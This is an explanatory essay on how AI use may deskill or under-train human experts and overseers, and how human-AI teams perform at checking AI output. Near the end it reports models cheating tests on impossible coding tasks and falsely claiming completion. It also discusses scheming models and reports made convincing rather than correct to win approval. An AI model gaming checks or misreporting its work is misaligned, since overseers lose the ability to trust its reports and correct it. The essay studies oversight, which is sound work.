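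Training doctors to use AI does not reliably keep its wrong advice from misleading them. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, to receive either sound advice from a language model or advice with serious errors in three of six cases. The physicians who received the faulty advice reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so doctors may find it hard to reject advice from any source.

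Automation bias and deskilling may still be connected. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers' own detection got worse when they expected help from AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a prompt may keep waiting when working without AI. If so, the Polish doctors' performance could have fallen within months even though they could still recognise an adenoma as well as before.

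### Trainees can learn from AI

AI may instead build skill in people who are still learning. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it. The improvement did not clearly last after they stopped using AI, but they did not end up worse than when they started.

In surgery, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* tested whether skills learned with AI carry over to work without it. Trainees practised robot-assisted stitching on a model of a kidney wound, and an AI system showed some of them the path an expert's instruments would take. The researchers tested everyone in three sessions without guidance. At the final assessment, trainees who had practised with guidance did better than the others on six key measures.

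The design of the system may matter here. A guide that shows how an expert moves gives the trainee something to imitate, while a box around a polyp shows only the answer. A trainee who always sees the box may never learn to search the bowel wall systematically, which would be never-skilling. *Reply to Lei et al* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026), by members of the group that wrote Europe's guidance on AI in endoscopy training, says the evidence is too weak to recommend when trainees should start using such tools. It also warns against letting fears of deskilling dominate, and compares AI to calculators, which weakened people's arithmetic but freed them for harder work.

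### More cancers found with AI

Patients can benefit from AI even while their doctors lose some skill at working without it, just as flying became safer while pilots practised less. The strongest evidence of this benefit is MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez also reviews. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

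The radiologists found more cancers with AI support, but they could have missed others that were more dangerous, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, which met the threshold the researchers had set in advance for showing that AI support was no worse. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it is not yet known whether AI support also saves lives.

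MASAI did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI afterwards. They also get less practice because they do 44% less reading. If that gradually weakened their skill, good results with the AI could hide the loss, as correct tax reports did at the accounting firm.

### How to find out

To settle whether AI causes skill loss, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test all of them without it. The Polish trial instead assigned patients to AI or no AI according to the date, and all the doctors used the system. It therefore had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI through the same winter and the same suspension of screening.

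Randomly assigning AI to medical facilities on a large scale is practical. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) describes a study in which the US Veterans Health Administration gave AI devices to randomly selected hospitals and clinics. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, with 42 facilities receiving the devices and 97 serving as controls, and found that AI raised detection regardless of the doctors' skill. The facilities with AI could also measure skill loss by switching it off on randomly chosen days and comparing their results on those days with those of the control facilities.

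Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. These trials need fewer doctors because each one serves as their own comparison. But if a loss of skill lasts, doctors who start with AI carry it into their period without AI, which distorts the comparison. Keeping some doctors away from AI throughout the trial would avoid this problem.

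Doctors could also examine the same set of recorded colonoscopies before the trial, at the end of it and some months after AI use ends. Every doctor would see the same adenomas, so changes in the patients could not affect the result. Recordings would not test how well a doctor handles the camera, so the trial would need real examinations too. Suppose the doctors who had used AI did worse than the others at the end of the trial. If they caught up within weeks of working without AI, they had probably become less attentive, but if they were still behind months later, they had probably lost skill.

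## Do people who use language models lose skills, or fail to gain them?

In randomised experiments on language models, some people get a chatbot, others do not, and then everyone works without one. Colonoscopy still lacks a randomised test of this kind. Most of the chatbot experiments last about an hour or less and involve people who are learning something new or solving simple problems.

### Fractions without the chatbot

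*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and people could skip any problem.

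The screening in that experiment was flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who could not do fractions, but people with AI could pass by asking it for answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left a stronger comparison group. The second experiment instead screened everyone with an unassisted pretest. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

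| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With the better screening, the gap on fractions shrank from 17 points to 6 and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the harm seems real but modest.

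These people probably did not lose a skill in the usual sense, since adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while the others could let the chatbot do them. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people get used to instant answers, which makes working alone feel slow. They tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would last an hour.

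In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%. They had done the same exercises as the group without AI but scored 12 points higher, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Such differences could also explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers, although the groups had done about equally well on the short pretest.

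In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to 704 people in Britain. Their chatbot offered guidance by default and a full solution only on explicit request. Fewer than 40% of people with the plain version requested a full solution. On the later test, the plain-version group solved 62% of the problems, compared with 65% for people without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who requested more full solutions did worse. For someone with a 62% chance of solving a test problem, requesting full solutions on another tenth of the exercises was associated with a chance of about 53%.

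Some randomly chosen participants also received a short message after each exercise about how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. The message roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half, though the second result was only just statistically significant. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence that asking for answers does harm than the comparison between people who chose to ask and people who did not. Awarding more points to people who did the work themselves had no clear effect on either outcome.

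### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied something closer to professional work. The research took place at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half of the programmers had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts.

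The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant. The gap in scores was widest on finding errors, a skill programmers need when checking a model's code. Programmers without AI had practised this skill during the task, because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

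Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
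| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Half of these people used the assistant in one of the last three ways and averaged about 69%, as high as the programmers without AI. The other half averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were more curious. The groups, with two to seven people each, are also too small to show which pattern works best.

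Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Greengrass suggests that senior doctors become novices again when they meet something new, and the same seems to be true of experienced programmers learning Trio with an AI assistant.

### Two chatbots in a school

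*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a trial of two versions of GPT-4 at a large secondary school in Turkey. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. During four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some classes practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answer, and some without AI.

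KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary version solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test that followed. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users then did about as well on the test as students who had worked alone. Because the researchers decided who got which version, the trial is strong evidence that the way a chatbot helps affects what people learn. It is less encouraging about tutoring, because the large gain in practice did not lead to higher test scores.

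Maier and colleagues note that students who had used the ordinary version did not realise it had hurt their later performance. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. An AI developer that judges an expert by work done with a chatbot could likewise overestimate what the expert can do alone.

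### People who learned more with AI

Not all the results show harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was just short of statistical significance. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, which happened only on the first test. More students in the AI group broke the rules, and leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the gain.

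In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about a tenth of the students who used AI, or some seven students, had it do the work for them, while most of the others asked for explanations. The essays from those who had AI do the work were rated far above those of students without it, but the advantage was gone a week later when everyone wrote unaided. Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other experiments and found an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many experiments in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about the chatbots people normally use.

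People can also learn from explanations that a model wrote in advance. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people practised algebra or statistics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the group with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than the group with no help, but the learning gains of the two groups with help did not differ significantly.

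Law students also benefited from AI in a trial described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. About 100 students first summarised a set of legal sources, with or without AI, and then analysed a client's problem without it. Those who had used AI for the summary wrote better analyses, which the researchers had not expected. One of the researchers wrote on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) that AI had probably helped the students understand the sources. The client's problem drew on those same sources, so the trial does not show that the students had become better at legal reasoning in general. In the last stage, all the students revised their work with AI, and some of the strongest drafts got worse.

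### Better Go after AlphaGo

The longest record of experts learning from a superhuman machine comes from the board game Go. In 2016 and 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality of players' decisions stayed about level for 66 years and then began to rise. Players also tried more new moves. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions.

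Professionals play their matches without AI, so the study measures experts' unassisted play over several years. But it has no comparison group, and other changes in training could have contributed. Players may also have memorised the openings AI programs play most often, which would raise their ratings without making them better at judging unfamiliar positions.

Go also gives players the quick, clear feedback that physicians rating chatbot answers lack. After a player chooses a move, a program can show how much it reduced their chance of winning. Professional players also have a reason to keep thinking, because they lose games if they stop, while a physician may face no consequences for agreeing with the machine.

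### Why AI helps some people and harms others

Reduced effort would explain the results of the fraction problems and the school trial, where people who had the chatbot do the exercises got less practice and did worse. But it matters which effort people save. The law students let AI do much of the summarising and were then tested on analysis. Contractor and Reyes's students spent less time writing and more time reading, and were then tested on their knowledge of the topic. In both cases, AI took over one part of the work and left people better prepared for another. Nobody tested whether the law students had become worse at summarising sources themselves.

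Answering before seeing the machine's answer probably helps, as it does in Go, because people find out where their own thinking went wrong. It does not seem essential, since the two programmers who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it scored highest, though two people are very little evidence. A fair test would show everyone the same answers and vary only whether they see them before or after giving their own.

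If this explanation is right, a lawyer who checks AI-written contracts could safely leave the formatting to a model, but letting the model decide which clauses look suspicious would take away the practice the lawyer needs to check its work.

Some researchers doubt that offloading work to machines does lasting harm. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. They add that language models might be different, because a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a language model can make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

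### Are overseers like the people in these experiments?

Most of the evidence concerns never-skilling. The programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and the Turkish students were learning new material. But the experts whom developers hire to judge AI output usually acquired their skill before language models existed. A 35-minute experiment cannot show whether they will lose it over years of work.

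Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, a trial in which senior patent lawyers did better without AI after working with an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. According to the registry entry *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which seems to describe the same trial, the lawyers worked for firms that draft patents for Google. Perhaps senior lawyers can tell what is good about a machine's draft and learn from it, while junior lawyers cannot. The result is reassuring about experienced overseers, at least over a short period. The only evidence Margondai and colleagues found that programmers lose existing skills was industry usage data and people's own reports.

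Even an experienced overseer has to keep learning. Suppose a programmer with ten years' experience has AI handle every new library for the next five. The programmer might still be excellent at checking older kinds of code but poor at checking what models now write. The programmer has forgotten nothing, but the effect on oversight is much the same as deskilling. Collins made his mistake about underground detectors in the same way, and a physician could make a similar one about a new class of drugs.

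### Where will the next experts come from?

People usually become experts by starting in a junior job, and much junior work is the routine research, analysis and writing that models now do well. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. It says AI may be partly responsible.

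That figure alone is weak evidence that AI is to blame, because it includes graduates in fields that AI has hardly touched, and companies that are cautious for any reason tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose work SIEPR cites, ran a better test by comparing occupations in American payroll records. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole company. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose in the same year that ChatGPT appeared. A company that had hired too many programmers in particular would show the same pattern. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody can yet say how large a part.

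Those who do get a training post may learn less in it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of doctors in specialist training in which 85.5% already used AI for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it. It also cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. It also mentions a second-year trainee who handed in a flawless AI-written patient note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

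A supervisor can discover that kind of gap only by asking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the difference in scores does not measure how much AI use hid students' lack of skill.

### When a paper no longer proves understanding

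In theoretical computer science, a correct proof of an important result used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the organisers of one of the field's leading conferences, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous STOC conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

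The organisers still allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but their experimental rules limit each person to five papers, make submissions public with the authors' names, and require each paper to have a video in which an author explains the work. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

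A video is a weaker check than an interview, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. In an interview, a committee can ask what happens to the proof without one of its assumptions, and a candidate who has only memorised the argument will probably get stuck. Developers could similarly ask the experts they hire to defend a rating without AI.

### What Anthropic's own staff fear

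The people who build language models also use them heavily. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Some worried that their deeper technical skills would fade as they handed more work to Claude. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires checking its work, which takes coding skills that may weaken through using Claude. Some employees did tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

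The study recorded what employees believed about their skills, but did not test how well they could code or find errors without AI. Such beliefs are unreliable, since the Turkish students did not notice that using their chatbot had harmed their learning. Anthropic's trial with Trio did test programmers' skills, but they were learning something new, so the trial does not show whether the company's engineers are losing skills they already have.

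## Can AI help make up for what overseers lose?

If overseers will always have a good AI checker, losing some of their unassisted skill may matter no more than getting worse at long division, which few people mind because they always have a calculator.

Earlier technologies give this view some support. Besides the classroom studies of calculators, Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Part of the link may run the other way, because people whose memory is failing may stop using computers. An AI checker also misses errors that somebody else has to find, whereas a calculator so rarely gets a sum wrong that nobody has to check it.

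### Catching what the machine misses

Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 100 serious errors. An AI checker catches 80 of them and an expert working alone catches 70. If their misses are independent, the expert also catches 70% of the 20 errors that the checker missed, so only 6 slip past both:

(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06

If the expert's skill fades until they catch only 40% of errors, 12 of the 100 errors slip past both the expert and the checker. An expert who simply adopts the checker's verdicts catches 80 errors, more than they ever did alone, but 20 slip through, as many as if the checker worked without an expert.

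An expert's overall catch rate can therefore be misleading. An expert might catch 70 errors, but mainly obvious ones that the checker also finds. If they catch 64 of the 80 errors the checker finds and only 6 of the 20 it misses, 14 errors get through. The faded expert, who catches 40 errors independently of the checker, catches 8 of the 20 it misses, so only 12 get through. The faded expert is far worse alone but slightly more useful alongside this checker, because they catch a larger share of the errors it misses.

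By this reasoning, it does no harm for overseers to forget how to spot errors that the AI reliably finds, as long as the AI is running. But the calculation assumes that an error is dealt with as soon as either the overseer or the AI flags it. In practice, both also raise false alarms, so when they disagree, someone has to decide which is right.

### Checking facts together

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The people were online workers, not professional fact-checkers. The AI system searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

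The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy by

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

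to 89.3%, better than either achieved alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tried nine ways of helping raters with the sentences the AI was unsure about. The best was to show only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, this help did not lower their accuracy (64.0% with it, 61.5% without). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments made no clear difference in either case, perhaps because they ignored much of the text.

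When people who had seen only the evidence decided the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the researchers let earlier participants return. In a later round, practised raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts was 90.3% accurate. The evidence no longer improved their ratings, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made their ratings worse. The raters' skill still affected the result, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

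### Harder questions, fewer corrections

Two follow-up studies covered a wider range of tasks and had less success. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI system's top two answers when the system's confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by catching the AI's errors.

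*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Some items resembled real oversight tasks, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Three raters voting together were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the items, the raters were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the raters or the model would therefore have been right 78.0% of the time.

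Nobody has found a reliable way to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups for doing this, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best-performing rule for each set-up, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than relying on the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Giving raters AI help made the referee's task harder. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all items on which people could have corrected the model therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. In another condition, Google's Gemini split each task into parts and asked raters to fill in or correct the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, so a developer looking only at that figure would have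 concluded that the help worked, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Raters who had help were also worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. They got 81.2% and 84.9% right with the two kinds of help, compared with 89.7% without help. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. But the result fits what Jain and colleagues found when raters saw the AI's verdicts.

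A second AI model could take over catching the first one's errors, but it would tend to miss the same ones. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with only 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A perfect referee would therefore have gained more from pairing either model with people than from pairing the two models. That advantage depends on people not copying the model's mistakes.

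### Physicians with a chatbot

The online raters in these studies had no special training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases and gave a random half of them access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. All 50 could use their normal reference works. They had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps.

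The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Inexperience may be one reason the physicians gained so little, since 29 of the 50 had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month. The researchers, by contrast, had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts. As with ClinConsensus, physicians may also have lost points for leaving out what they thought obvious. GPT-4 received cases that clinicians had already summarised, so it did not have to question a patient or decide which details mattered.

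Sánchez counts this as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but the review excluded preprints. In a related trial with 92 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, those with GPT-4 did score higher on questions about managing a patient's care. Later studies also found larger benefits from AI. The scores below are percentages and can be compared only within a row.

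| Study | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Collaborative version of GPT-4, 2025 | 75 | 82 to 85 | 87 to 90 |
| Skin-disease assistant with citations, 2026 | 71 | 83 | about 88 |

In the study in the second row, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4 to form its own view of a case, compare it with the clinician's and point out where the two disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. This brought them close to the AI's level, but not above it. When the clinician went first, the clinician's answer also seemed to influence GPT-4's view, even though GPT-4 had been told to form its own. A second opinion influenced by the first catches fewer errors than an independent one.

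The skin-disease assistant in the last row answered questions and cited medical sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer first, then see the assistant's answer and sources, and then decide whether to change their own answer. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to. The wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible, so the citations may not fully explain the difference. Still, evidence seems to affect people differently when it comes with a verdict than when they have to reach their own, as raters did in Jain and colleagues'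 most successful condition.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, and cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The 101 physicians wrote better plans with AI help than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it.

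So each had something to add, but the physicians did not make full use of it. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, since it often counted a step as missing if a plan only implied it. Physicians may also have been short of time, since those who used the chatbot averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it. But deciding which of a model's suggestions belong in a plan takes clinical skill.

### What a machine can check without an expert

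AI help works best when nobody has to take the AI's word for anything. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes *crisp* tasks, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree, from *fuzzy* ones, which lack clear criteria. Proving a mathematical result is a crisp task. Language models have written convincing proofs that were false, but a mathematician can require a proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A reader can then rely on the result without being able to follow the proof.

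Lean cannot check whether someone has proved the right statement. For the natural numbers, which have no negatives, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a theorem about differences can be correct in Lean and still mean something its author did not intend. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is also easy to prove, but worthless. A mathematician still has to read the definitions and the statement, and judge whether the result matters. That usually takes much less time than checking the proof, so Lean replaces a large part of the expert's work.

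Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test. In medicine, a computer can check whether a dose exceeds the recommended maximum, but not whether a frail patient would want the treatment.

### Judging whether a model is safe

Bowkis and colleagues discuss a task that offers hardly any such checks. Some AI developers hope that AI agents will do a growing share of the research into whether the next, more capable model is safe. This research would produce an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an estimate depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

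One reason is that developers can't directly measure whether a powerful model would do serious harm, because they can't give it the chance and wait to see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these reveal about what the model would do in the world.

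Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance is still one in ten. An expert who copies the checker creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a worse problem when AI agents do the research, because copies of one model have the same training and therefore make many of the same mistakes.

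Scientists usually correct such errors by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to give up the idea. That mistake harmed nobody, but a single overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the error.

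Training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model's research reports contain twenty kinds of error, and reviewers can recognise twelve of them. Training discourages those twelve, because reports that contain them get lower ratings. It doesn't directly discourage the other eight, and may encourage any that make a report more convincing. Eventually reviewers find nothing wrong, although eight kinds of error remain. If reviewers had lost some skill and could recognise only eight kinds, twelve would remain, and the reports would look just as flawless to them.

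The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect is. Writing a correct report is often the easiest way to win approval, so training may also remove many errors that reviewers would have missed. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of cases. Models clearly misreport their work, but researchers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many errors go unnoticed.

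One possible remedy is to split a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge more reliably. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still require judgment, and that existing methods cannot properly recombine answers whose errors are related. They suggest testing new methods on tasks that experts can judge but novices cannot, to see whether the methods help the novices. Such tests work only if the experts' judgment is still sound.

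### How weakened experts could weaken the next judge

Experts who have lost skill, or have started to follow the AI they use, can pass their errors on to the next reward model or automated judge, which may then advise the next group of experts. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of such a feedback loop, in which training reinforces poor oversight. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. If a developer trains on those approvals, a careless click counts as evidence that the agent acted correctly.

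When a developer trains a new judge on an expert's labels, the usual quality check is to test it on more of that expert's labels. If the expert adopts every verdict of a checker that misses 20% of errors, the new judge might match the expert perfectly and still miss the same 20%, so the test would not reveal the problem.

Adding more experts would not help much if they all used the same assistant, because a majority vote cannot cancel mistakes that they share.

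Researchers have observed parts of this loop, but nobody seems to have followed it all the way round.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Experts who work with AI become worse without it | Disputed: doctors in Poland found fewer growths, but studies in Japan and Norway found no clear decline |
| People who see AI advice repeat its errors in their own verdicts | Observed in experiments with online raters and physicians, but not measured in developers' own rating work |
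| A model trained on faulty verdicts produces worse answers | Observed on a small scale, with faulty verdicts from an automated judge instead of experts |
| The next automated judge inherits the experts' errors and misleads other experts | Inferred |
| The errors grow with each round | Inferred |

The second step is the best supported, and it does not require any lasting loss of skill. An expert who accepts the AI's mistaken verdict while rating supplies the same faulty label whether or not they could still have found the error alone. The loop could therefore start even if the colonoscopy studies eventually show no deskilling.

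The last step is the least certain, because developers also train models on mathematics and code that a machine can check, and they may find a faulty judge when users complain or a newer model disagrees with it. Errors are most likely to persist where neither of these happens, such as in advice whose consequences appear years later.

### New skills or old ones?

Margondai and colleagues accept that people are losing ground to AI on many well-defined tasks, and conclude that people should move from producing most of the work themselves to specifying what they want, verifying the results and overseeing the process. On this view, knowing where a model tends to invent precedents is more important for a lawyer than knowing how to draft a standard contract quickly. The researchers say that experiments support this shift, but that labour-market data barely show it yet.

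The new skills seem valuable. Raters who know that an AI's verdict will sway them can look at the evidence first, and physicians can learn to question citations that only appear to support an answer. But both also need to know the subject. To see that a citation does not support a diagnosis, a physician has to understand the disease as well as how language models tend to behave.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly reply that people need solid knowledge of a field to step in when automation fails. They cite research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also relied too much on AI when the work was slightly outside their field, for example in a programming language they did not know.

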